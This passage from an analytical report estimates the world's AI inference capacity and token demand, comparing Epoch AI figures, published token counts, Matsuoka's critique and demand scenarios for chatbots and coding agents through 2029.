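Reusing the cache puts more pressure on memory. At 128,000 tokens, each session's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack has to read it repeatedly while the model writes. Operators also have to store it between steps, and SemiAnalysis describes them moving parts of it from HBM to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. So as agents do more work, they may need more memory than the added calculation would suggest. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, argues that the ratio of calculation to memory bandwidth and capacity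 varies substantially with the agent's task and the model's design. If so, two workloads that need the same number of H100e may need quite different chips.

### One model and one family of chips

Kimi K2.6 was already behind the best closed models in May, when it scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), so Kimi K2.6 is now roughly a year and a half behind.

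Companies don't publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders don't know how many tokens the same racks could produce with them. Epoch AI guesses from prices. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged about $30 for GPT-5.5, or 7.5 times as much. If half of OpenAI's price is gross profit and Moonshot sells at close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token. Racks that can produce 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi would then produce only about 5 billion with GPT-5.5. But the profit margins are also guesses, and price is an indirect guide to size.

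The estimate also covers only the Blackwell racks, which made up about 40% of total AI compute by peak speed. If the other 60%, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums, produced as many tokens per unit of peak speed, the world's capacity with Kimi would be 50 billion tokens a second at the shortest prompt length. Older chips probably produce fewer. On the other hand, Epoch AI assumes that every rack serves users all the time, whereas OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training. Epoch AI also counts some racks that Nvidia had sold but that were not yet running. These errors only partly cancel, so the estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of work than for judging the world's total capacity.

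### How fast capacity is growing

For a model of fixed size and prompts of fixed length, Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to produce tokens to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Total computing speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits growth in capacity. Capacity can grow faster for a while if memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, but Epoch AI found little difference between short and long prompts.

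Epoch AI estimates the growth of bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments of a chip by that chip's known bandwidth. The estimate is least certain for Nvidia's previous generation, the H100 and H200. These chips have different memory, but Nvidia reported their sales together, so Epoch AI used six public data points to estimate how quickly customers switched from the H100 to the H200.

Li's figures show yearly growth of 2.6 times for 8-bit compute and 4.6 times for agents' inference, so a rate of 3.4 looks too high for calculating speed and too low for inference. The 4.6 figure relies on a new index that *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced in November. The index compares chips by their calculating speed, their memory and the connections between chips, and it uses the GB300 as its unit.

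If calculating speed had been the limit, as the May estimate assumed for the long run, capacity would have grown about 2.6 times. It grew nearly twice that much because newer systems have improved more in memory and connections than in peak speed. In an extreme example from Nvidia's developer site, a GB300 rack tested on how many coding agents it could run at once supported up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the older H200. A GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times an H200's, and it draws about twice the power. The 20-fold figure is a maximum, and Nvidia chose which speed target to report, but H100e clearly understates how much better the new racks are at this work.

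Over three years, capacity would multiply by 18 if it grew 2.6 times a year and by 97 if it grew 4.6 times a year. The higher rate is less safe to extrapolate because it covers a single year, and part of that year's gain probably came from switching to racks of 72 closely connected GPUs, a switch that buyers cannot repeat.

Still, each new generation has brought further gains. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a report on a September industry speed test, says a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300. Software improvements had also made Nvidia's existing hardware up to 1.6 times as fast as it was in the previous version of the test.

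The 3.4-fold growth counts only hardware, and software can add large gains on top of it. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's system, Maxwell, rewrote the software for running a DeepSeek model on Nvidia B200s, tripling the chips' peak output compared with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. One result on one model is weak evidence about average gains, and large AI developers may already use software better than vLLM. But a developer that got even half of that improvement across its whole fleet could serve twice as many tokens with the same chips.

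### How many agents could run at once

Buyers of agents care more about how much work the agents can do than about how many tokens they produce. Epoch AI's October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, counts an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They treat HBM as the bottleneck in chip production, so they start with projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027, work out how many GB300-equivalents that memory could supply, and multiply by the number of agents each one can run.

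The result, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, is that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million people. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model that anyone can download, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents.

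These numbers are upper limits on what the chips could do for users. They assume that no chips are used for training, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use. If TSMC's wafers are scarcer than memory, there will also be fewer chips than estimated from HBM shipments. Hours are also a poor measure of work, since agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their output varies.

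The May estimate gives a rough check on the October estimate for the most capable models. At 35 tokens a second per session, the May estimate's 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs could run about 570 million sessions with 8,000-token prompts, or 170 per GPU, but only about 14 million with 128,000-token prompts, or 4 per GPU. The HBM that chipmakers wanted in 2026 alone would be enough for about 15 million GB300s, so even 171 million agents would be fewer than 12 per GPU. The October estimate is therefore much closer to the long-prompt case, as expected for agents that work through long tasks.

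The choice of model affects the number of agents even more than the uncertainty about any one model does. The same chips can run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. Suppose a forecaster is confident that businesses will want 100 million agents running at the end of 2027. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is good enough for the work, running them will take about 5% of the chips that could be made with the HBM shipped from 2025 to 2027. Running them on the most capable models would take between 60% and 300% of that number.

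## What counts of tokens say about demand

Some AI companies publish how many tokens their models process, and forecasters often extrapolate these counts to estimate future demand. Some companies report tokens per minute and others per day, week or month, and their counts include different things.

### The published counts

Google publishes two token counts. The larger was over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month "across our surfaces" in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). It appears to cover the AI summaries in search results, the Gemini chatbot, outside customers and Google's own programmers, whose AI tools used about 3% of the total. The smaller count covers only Google's APIs, which let other companies' software call its models. It reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass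 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the technology newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter worldwide. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the company routed 250 trillion tokens between customers and models in the last full week of November. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026) cites an official count for China and a higher one from a third party.

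The figures for Microsoft and OpenAI are much older. *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes Microsoft's figure for Foundry, the company's service for running models. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it generated about 100 billion words a day in February 2024.

| Count | Date | As published | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
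| World (Exponential View) | cited May 2026 | 40 quadrillion a quarter | 5 billion |
| China, third-party | February 2026 | 180 trillion a day | 2.1 billion |
| China, official | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 1.6 billion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 1.2 billion |
| Google, APIs only | third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 530 million |
| OpenRouter | late November 2026 | 250 trillion a week | 410 million |
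| Microsoft Foundry | March 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 19 million |
| OpenAI, output only | February 2024 | 100 billion words a day | 1.5 million |

Adding these totals together would count some tokens twice. A request that reaches Google's Gemini through OpenRouter can appear in both companies' counts. Chinese models handled over half of OpenRouter's traffic in late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and some of that traffic may also be in China's total.

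OpenAI's figure counts only the tokens its models generated, while most of the others seem to include input tokens as well. Epoch AI thinks Google's total very likely includes both. If Google's models process eight input tokens for each one they generate, they generate only about 130 million of their 1.2 billion tokens a second.

Estimates of total token use worldwide are rough. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast that Matsuoka cites, expects use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. That implies 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, but Exponential View's estimate is 13 quadrillion. An earlier estimate, which Litowitz and colleagues quote, put worldwide use at 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025. The bottom of that range was too low, because Google alone was already processing over 30 trillion a day.

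### Growth in use against growth in supply

Epoch AI found that Google's token total and Exponential View's had both been growing about tenfold a year. It compared this with the 3.4-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to produce tokens, and concluded that a shortage of compute was probably near. Google's own figures show slightly slower growth from May 2025 to May 2026, when its monthly total rose 6.7-fold, from 480 trillion tokens to 3.2 quadrillion. It had risen 49-fold the year before.

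Epoch AI's argument depends on the growth rates, because the chips could in principle handle far more tokens than the world was using. Nvidia's Blackwell racks could read and write 65 to 180 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. If Exponential View's estimate of 5 billion a second includes tokens read, that is 13 to 36 times what the world was using. In practice, larger models and training left much less spare capacity. But at face value, these figures imply that use growing tenfold a year would catch up with capacity in 2.4 to 3.3 years, while use growing 2.5 times a year never would.

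The two growth rates are also hard to compare, because the 3.4-fold figure is for a fixed model, while the token counts cover whatever models people used. If the number of tokens really grew tenfold in a year when capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the average token must have needed only about a third as much compute as before, unless companies also used idle chips or moved chips from training. So the compute behind those tokens probably grew much less than tenfold.

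Epoch AI similarly suggests that smaller and more efficient models allowed token use to grow so fast. It also warns that prices changed over the period, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth came from small models and how much from large ones. Its claim that demand is growing faster than supply "at fixed model size and price" is therefore an inference from token counts that don't control for either.

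The counts could also understate demand, since they include only requests that companies could serve. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described Google as "supply constrained" in July.

### The case against the counts

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, argued in July 2026 that token counts greatly exaggerate the growth of demand. He reads the main public counts as showing growth of four to seven times a year, and thinks underlying demand is growing only two to three times a year.

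Some of Matsuoka's objections concern tokens that users might not pay for. Google decides how often to put an AI summary above its search results, so its token count partly reflects its product decisions. Chinese companies have been selling tokens below cost in a price war, and some of that use would disappear at normal prices. Agents use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, largely because they reread text, and he expects businesses to cut the rereading first when they try to save money.

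The available token counts may also be unrepresentative. OpenRouter's traffic grows when customers who used to buy directly from a model's developer switch to OpenRouter, even if they use no more tokens than before. Use of agents rose sharply around February 2026, so annual growth rates calculated that spring extrapolate from a few months of unusually fast growth. Companies are also more likely to publish their token counts when the counts are impressive.

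Matsuoka also argues that investors should track dollars as well as tokens. When he wrote, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of around $1 per million tokens, while the best closed models charged $25 to $30 per million tokens of output. If most of the growth is in very cheap tokens, use can rise quickly while revenue barely grows.

These are all reasonable concerns, but Matsuoka doesn't show how he gets from them to two to three times a year. The estimate is a judgement that allows for all of them together. (He credits ChatGPT, which reviewed drafts of the paper, with contributing to this critique.)

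The size of the adjustment is hard to justify, because a constant bias has no effect on a growth rate. Suppose half of Google's tokens went to summaries that nobody wanted, both last year and this year. Google's total would be twice the number of useful tokens, but useful tokens would still have grown 6.7-fold. To turn fourfold growth into twofold, the useful share of tokens has to halve in a single year, and to turn sevenfold growth into threefold, it has to fall by 57%. For the adjustment to hold for three years, the useful share must fall to an eighth of its original level or less.

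### Testing the adjustment

Removing search summaries from Google's token count would lower the total a lot but would hardly change its growth. Google's API count allows a fairly direct test of this because it excludes the summaries. The APIs accounted for about 24% of Google's total in October 2025, when Google (2025) reported 7 billion API tokens a minute, and 26% in May 2026. The rest of Google's token use, including the summaries, was therefore growing at about the same rate as API use by outside customers.

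The API count rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to 10, 16, 22 and then nearly 32 billion over four quarters. It grew about 4.6-fold in a year, well above Matsuoka's range. Growth was much faster before that. Tunguz (2026) calculates that Google's API use grew 52-fold in the year to the end of 2025.

Whether users asked for the summaries may not matter much for a chip forecast, because Google needs chips to produce them either way. Google pays for that compute because it expects to benefit, and Pichai says people use Search more when they use its AI features. But Matsuoka's objection shows that this part of demand depends on one company's decisions, since Google could show fewer summaries or produce them with a smaller model.

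Migration to OpenRouter looks like a bigger problem, at least for anyone who treats OpenRouter as a sample of the market. Its traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion a year later, a 46-fold increase. Over roughly the same period, it grew from about 5% of the size of Google's API traffic to more than three quarters. OpenRouter attributes the growth mainly to agents and to better models that anyone can download. Customers probably moved some of this traffic from elsewhere, but the published totals don't show how much. Migration matters less for the world total, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second in late May.

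The evidence supports Matsuoka much better on rereading. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, and in October input made up 99% of the tokens they used. An average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, 24 times as many as the 3,500 in a person's. But it cost only about seven times as much at November's average prices, because operators charge much less for reread text that is already in the cache. A shift from people to agents therefore raises the token count much more than it raises spending.

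Rereading by agents can't explain all of OpenRouter's growth, because traffic from accounts that OpenRouter doesn't classify as agents rose about twelvefold, from roughly 4 trillion tokens a week to 52 trillion.

Cheap models further widened the gap between growth in tokens and growth in spending. The share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to freely downloadable models rose from 31% to 78% in a year, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending, so a token from a closed model brought in about ten times as much as one from a downloadable model. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on the platform rose 52-fold, while spending rose 8.4-fold.

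Spending is probably a better guide to compute than the number of tokens, since tokens that take little compute tend to be cheap. It is still a rough guide, because prices also depend on profit margins. Judged by spending, the token count overstated growth by a factor of six in less than a year, a much larger correction than Matsuoka's. But spending on OpenRouter still grew much faster than two to three times a year, and we don't know how much of that spending moved there from other sellers.

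Matsuoka doesn't estimate how much Chinese use depends on prices below cost, so readers can't check that part of his adjustment.

### Has growth slowed since July?

Matsuoka thought even an estimate of two- to threefold annual growth might be too high. He argued that in the second quarter of 2026 businesses had switched from using as many tokens as possible to using as few as possible, which would make earlier growth rates a poor guide to the future. He wanted two quarters of new data before trusting any estimate.

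Token counts since then don't show a slowdown. Google's API traffic grew 40% in the third quarter, a rate that would nearly quadruple it in a year. OpenRouter's traffic grew eightfold between late May and late November. Businesses may well be using fewer tokens per task, but if so, the number of tasks has grown more than enough to make up for it.

Spending data give Matsuoka some support. His warning sign for a crash is two consecutive quarters in which token use keeps growing while revenue stalls. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that in the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 39% while spending was flat. OpenRouter says spending has lagged behind token use since early October and suggests that customers may be managing their costs more carefully. So far, the data cover less than one quarter and come from one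 platform.

People have misread a few months of data before. In October 2025, Tunguz's *Is token consumption slowing down* pointed out that Google's monthly token total had been growing by 250 trillion a month in early summer but by only 107 trillion a month since. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* also reported that growth had slowed. Over the next seven months, the monthly total grew by an average of about 270 trillion a month.

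The early summer figures may have been unusually high because of a change in Google's models. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* notes that Gemini Flash 2.5, a model that reasons before it answers, used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version. When a company introduces a model like that, its token count can jump even if people ask no more questions. Growth then appears to slow once most users have switched.

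The number of tokens that customers chose to buy seems to have grown more than two- to threefold in the year to autumn 2026. Google's API count suggests growth closer to four- or fivefold. How fast the compute behind those tokens grew is much less clear, because Google doesn't say which models its customers used.

### Three years at each growth rate

Over three years, the different measures imply these multiples:

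| Measure | Growth per year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's tokens, year to November 2026 | 46x | 97,000 |
| World token use, according to Epoch AI | 10x | 1,000 |
| Google's total, year to May 2026 | 6.7x | 300 |
| Google's APIs, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 4.6x | 97 |
| World capacity with a fixed model, according to Epoch AI | 3.4x | 39 |
| Underlying demand, according to Matsuoka | 2–3x | 8–27 |
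| Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2026 to 2030 | 2.2x | 11 |

At 2.5 times a year, the middle of Matsuoka's range, demand would grow about 16-fold in three years, compared with a thousandfold at Epoch AI's rate. A forecaster could predict tenfold, hundredfold or much larger growth by choosing a different measure, without changing any assumption about what AI will be able to do or who will use it.

The choice also determines whether demand outgrows supply. If the world's capacity grows 39-fold in three years and demand for tokens grows 16-fold, capacity per token demanded will be about two and a half times what it is today. For token use to grow a thousandfold on the same hardware, the average token would have to take about 96% less compute. Smaller models, reused text and better software might achieve that, but then a thousandfold rise in tokens would require only about 39 times today's compute.

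## Building up demand from chatbots and coding agents

A forecaster can extrapolate a token count without any view on who will use AI or for what. To make those assumptions explicit, analysts build demand up from five factors:

- compute = users × tasks per user × model calls per task × tokens per call × compute per token

A task can be a question to a chatbot or a bug to fix, and a call is a single request to the model. A simple question takes one call, while a coding agent may make a hundred calls to fix one bug. Because the five factors multiply, doubling all of them raises demand 32-fold, and a forecaster who overestimates each by 50% ends up with a demand estimate 7.6 times the true figure.

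### Chatbots

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app each have about a billion users. In China, ByteDance's Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen app had over 200 million monthly users by January 2026, according to *Demand and revenue gap*, an unsigned set of notes on AI companies. Many people use more than one chatbot, so adding these numbers would count some people more than once.

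If a billion people each asked a chatbot five questions a day, with one call per question, they would use about 200 million tokens a second. This assumes 3,500 tokens per call, the average for a request from a person on OpenRouter, or 17,500 tokens per user per day. The total is 4% of the 5 billion tokens a second that Exponential View estimated for the whole world. Five questions is a guess, but twenty would raise the share to only 16%.

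Estimates of OpenAI's compute also suggest that chatbots need fairly little. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100e to serve customers in December 2025, each H100e served about 1,150 customers. At that rate, serving all eight billion people on Earth would take 7 million H100e, about a third of the world's compute in March 2026. That figure is too high for chatbots alone, because OpenAI's customers include programmers and companies that build its models into their own software.

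ChatGPT's user base could grow eightfold at most, and in practice much less, since many people are small children, have no internet access or prefer a rival. Growth in users therefore can't raise total demand for AI compute tenfold.

Use per person has more room to grow. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that in mid-2024 the world used about 125 tokens per person per day, roughly a paragraph. Exponential View's figure for 2026 works out to 54,000. An average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or some 21,000 tokens, so AI models already process about two and a half times as much text as humanity speaks. People read only a small part of that text. The rest is mostly models' input, or text they generate while working out an answer, and human attention doesn't limit how much of it they can process.

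Reasoning can quickly raise use per person, as the 17-fold jump in tokens with Gemini Flash 2.5 showed. Voice lets people use a chatbot while they drive or cook. Images and video can take far more compute than a short written answer. A user who makes a few video clips may need more compute than one who asks questions all day.

If everyone on Earth used a chatbot and each person needed ten times as much compute as an OpenAI customer does now, chatbots would need 70 million H100e. That is 80 times what OpenAI used to serve its customers in December 2025, but only three and a half times the world's total compute in March 2026. For total demand to grow tenfold or more, most of the growth would have to come from other uses.

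### Why coding agents use so many tokens

A language model has no memory between calls, so a coding agent has to resend the whole record at every step: the instructions, the files it has opened, the commands it has run and their results. Cached text still counts as tokens.

The total number of tokens the model reads grows faster than the number of steps, because it rereads the whole record at each step. Suppose a task starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000. The model reads 245,000 tokens over ten steps and almost 7 million over a hundred, 28 times as many. The record is about 120,000 tokens long by the end, so the model has read the equivalent of the full record nearly 60 times.

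Measurements of real agents show the same pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as chats about code, mainly because of the growing input. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and found that the median call from their coding agents had about 400 times as many input tokens as output tokens. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) cites TraceLab, a measurement in which the median call from a coding agent had 119,000 tokens already in the cache and 875 new ones.

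Requests are also getting longer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, and estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell over the same period. At that rate of growth, requests would become about six times as long in a year. From October's average, they could grow about eightfold before reaching a million tokens, the most that leading models accepted in spring 2026.

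Longer requests probably account for a large part of the recent growth in agents' token use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenRouter's records and counted a response as an agent's if it ended by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or open a file. Daily tokens from such responses rose about elevenfold between March and September 2026. If all agents' requests lengthened as quickly as coding agents' did, the number of requests rose only about fourfold.

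When requests get longer, compute grows a lot, but less than the token count, because most of the additional tokens are in the cache. By Epoch AI's formulas for Kimi K2.6, each new token takes about 2.3 times as much calculation with 118,000 tokens of context as with 41,000. The chips also have to read a cache nearly three times as large for each token they write.

### What the world's software engineers could use

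Epoch AI used two press reports to estimate how many tokens software engineers might want. One said that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. The other said that Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23.5 million per employee per day. If models process 25 input tokens for each output token, that includes just under 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

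Epoch AI calculates that $300 would buy about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the input tokens that go with them. For Kimi, that works out to $12 per million output tokens, three times the listed price of $4, because two thirds of the money pays for input.

The world has about 30 million software engineers. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47% of developers said they used AI daily, which implies about 14 million engineers. Multiplying gives the range that Epoch AI reports as 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second:

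| Assumed use per engineer | Output tokens per day | Output tokens per second for 14 million engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Average Meta employee | 1 million | 160 million |
| $300 a day on Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 820 million |
| $300 a day on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

If 14 million engineers used AI as heavily as Meta's employees do, they would use 3.8 billion tokens a second, counting input as well as output, compared with 200 million for the billion users in the chatbot example.

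These figures are better read as estimates of what engineers might use if their employers allowed as much use as Apple or Meta. With input included, the top of the range is about 106 billion tokens a second, over twenty times Exponential View's estimate of all the tokens the world was using. Even the lowest row would be three quarters of that estimate, so most engineers must have been using much less than Meta's staff. The top row in dollars is also implausible as a description of current use, since 14 million engineers spending $300 on each of 250 working days would spend over $1 trillion a year.

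The bottom of the range is uncertain too. In October, agents on OpenRouter read about 99 tokens for each one they wrote. At that ratio, Meta's 60 trillion tokens include only about 240,000 output tokens per employee per day, and the estimate for 14 million engineers falls to under 40 million output tokens a second. Estimates of the number of engineers range from 20 million to 50 million. But Meta's average covers all its employees, so its engineers probably used more than 1 million tokens each.

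Heavy users are a poor guide to the average. In the five weeks that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the JetBrains engineer at the 90th percentile used 4.3 times as many tokens as the median engineer and 71 times as many as the one at the 10th percentile. These figures exclude the 178 engineers, out of 584 in the original sample, who had no recorded use of the company's agents. Some of them may have used chatbots or other tools that the company didn't track.

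### A tenfold and a hundredfold scenario

The same formula can produce tenfold or hundredfold growth from assumptions that are each fairly modest. The two illustrative scenarios below cover the compute used by AI agents from December 2026 to December 2029. Both start from 14 million daily users and assume that the price of renting an accelerator stays constant.

| Factor | Saturation within software | Spread to other office work |
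|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 28 million (2x) | 140 million (10x) |
| Tasks per user | 2x | 2x |
| Model calls per task | 2.5x | 5x |
| Tokens per call | 2x | 2x |
| Compute per token | 0.5x | 0.5x |
| **Total compute** | **10x** | **100x** |

In the saturation scenario, nearly all software engineers use agents by 2029, and each engineer gives them about five times as much work as today's users do. That is similar to the gap between the median JetBrains engineer and the one at the 90th percentile, so today's heavy use becomes typical. Agents are still used mainly to write software, so growth then slows because few engineers are left to adopt them.

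In the spread scenario, another 112 million office workers, slightly more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States, use agents as heavily as engineers do. Agents also run unattended for longer, which doubles the number of calls per task. Compared with the saturation scenario, the additional users increase demand fivefold, and the additional calls double it again. The assumptions about models and chips are the same in both scenarios.

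The saturation scenario requires agents' compute to grow 2.2-fold a year, slightly less than the recent growth in chip sales, while the spread scenario requires it to grow 4.6-fold. If the price of compute stays constant, buyers' spending on it has to grow just as fast.

These scenarios can also be expressed as numbers of agents. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million a day, so the average Meta employee uses the equivalent of about a third of an agent. If all 14 million engineers used as much, they would need 4.7 million agents running at once. Tenfold growth would bring that to 47 million and hundredfold growth to 470 million. Li and Bye estimated that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents with the most capable models. Those chips might be enough for the saturation scenario two years early, but the spread scenario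 would need three to fourteen times as many. Both scenarios would probably need fewer agents than this, since most engineers use less than Meta's staff.

The results depend heavily on the current number of daily users. The figure of 14 million is based on a mid-2025 survey, and more engineers use AI now. If there are already 21 million, the number of users can grow by only a third in the saturation scenario, and total compute rises about sevenfold instead of tenfold.

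### Is the coding market filling up?

Company budgets provide the first evidence of saturation. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It then capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is about $70 per working day, less than a quarter of Apple's reported allowance. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's compute cost far more than its employees.

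Some of the earlier use was also wasteful. For a while, technology companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and someone at Meta made a ranking of staff by token use, which others tried to top. The ranking came down after press reports. Engineers who use tokens to win a contest will use fewer when it ends. Meta's 60 trillion tokens may include some used for this purpose.

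Companies have reason to question what they get for their spending on tokens. At JetBrains, an engineer who used twice as many tokens as usual in a week made only about 10% more commits, the saved changes that programmers add to a codebase. Agarwal and colleagues also cite data from vendors of tools that track programmers' work. In one dataset, developers who spent ten times as much on tokens got about twice as many changes accepted. In another, accepted changes per dollar fell by about 70% during 2026. The vendors have disclosed only part of their methods, and engineers choose when to use agents, so none of these figures measures how much code the additional tokens produced. Uber's chief operating officer nonetheless drew a similar conclusion, saying that the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet".

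Companies can probably save money by using fewer tokens without getting much less work done. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) tested every intermediate program that coding agents wrote and found that the agents often kept working after they had a correct one. Gemma, a small model from Google, typically needed about 2,000 tokens to write its first correct program in the language Rust, and then wrote another 7,300.

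In May 2026, Benzinga's *AI Coding Trade Showing Cracks?* quoted the researcher Rihard Jarc, who said that growth in coding tools such as Claude Code had slowed since the start of the year. He suggested that either compute was short or many customers had used up their budgets. These explanations have opposite implications for chip demand, and it's unclear from the slowdown alone which is right.

In December, SemiAnalysis went further and said the market for AI coding was approaching saturation. According to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026), a Chinese news report on its forecast, SemiAnalysis thinks that token use is still rising but falling prices are reducing AI developers' new revenue, and that better models no longer reliably bring in more money.

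Much of this evidence concerns spending more than tokens. Uber overran its budget because its employees wanted more tokens than it had planned for, which is a sign of strong demand when employees pay nothing. Uber's cap is also quite generous. If all 14 million engineers spent $1,500 a month on Claude Opus 4.7, they would use about 140 million output tokens a second, nearly as many as in the Meta row above, at a cost of about $250 billion a year. Caps like Uber's make the top of Epoch AI's range look unrealistic but hardly affect the bottom.

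Token use has also kept growing since companies began to cut back. Between May and September, agents' daily tokens on OpenRouter rose about sixfold, though some of that growth may have come from customers switching from other sellers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents. The consultancy Bain found that token use grew by 450% in 2025 while prices halved. *Cracking the Code*, a report from the investment bank William Blair, likewise argues that companies will want more software when it becomes cheaper to write.

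Engineers' demand for agents could keep growing even if their use of agents to write code levels off. In a survey of JetBrains employees, people in technical roles rated the agents they used, and in 89% of those ratings they had used the agent that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning. Commits don't capture the value of this work, and it could help explain why token use and commits are so weakly related.

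The case for saturation is therefore strongest for spending per engineer, because employers have begun to limit it and the measured return on additional tokens is low. But the saturation scenario already allows for such a slowdown and still leads to ten times today's compute. Demand would stop well short of that only if engineers used agents for little more than they do now, or if models became much cheaper to run and people didn't give them more work.

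### Agents outside software

Agents have begun to spread beyond programming, but it is hard to tell how far. Borri and colleagues report how OpenRouter classified a small sample of its requests between June and October 2026:

| Type of task | Share of tokens | Average tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 33.2% | 61,007 |
| Agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow | 33.3% | 48,282 |
| Everything else | 33.5% | 9,477 |

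An agent task uses almost as many tokens per request as a coding task. This supports the spread scenario's assumption that other office workers could use agents as heavily as engineers do, although the people running these agent tasks may themselves be engineers.

Professions other than programming still seem to use little AI. Zhang and colleagues report that programming made up 51% of the tokens OpenRouter could classify between May 2025 and October 2026. Finance, law, health and marketing together made up about 5%, a tenth of programming's share. In the spread scenario, office workers outside software end up using four times as much as engineers, so the ratio would have to rise about fortyfold in three years. OpenRouter's data probably understate these professions' use, because large companies often buy directly from AI developers.

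Hiring data offer some indirect evidence. Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's share price moved with the growth of agents' token use. Companies whose share prices followed it more closely later advertised fewer new jobs. This held in all five broad industries they examined, and the effect was largest in health. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so this doesn't show that health companies were already using many tokens.

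Whether agents spread may depend on how long they can work without help. One person can supervise only a few agents that need checking every ten minutes, but could keep dozens running if they can work alone for days. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

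The time horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, models will be able to complete tasks of about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, by November 2027. The spread scenario requires agents to make only five times as many calls per task by the end of 2029, so even a much slower trend could be enough.

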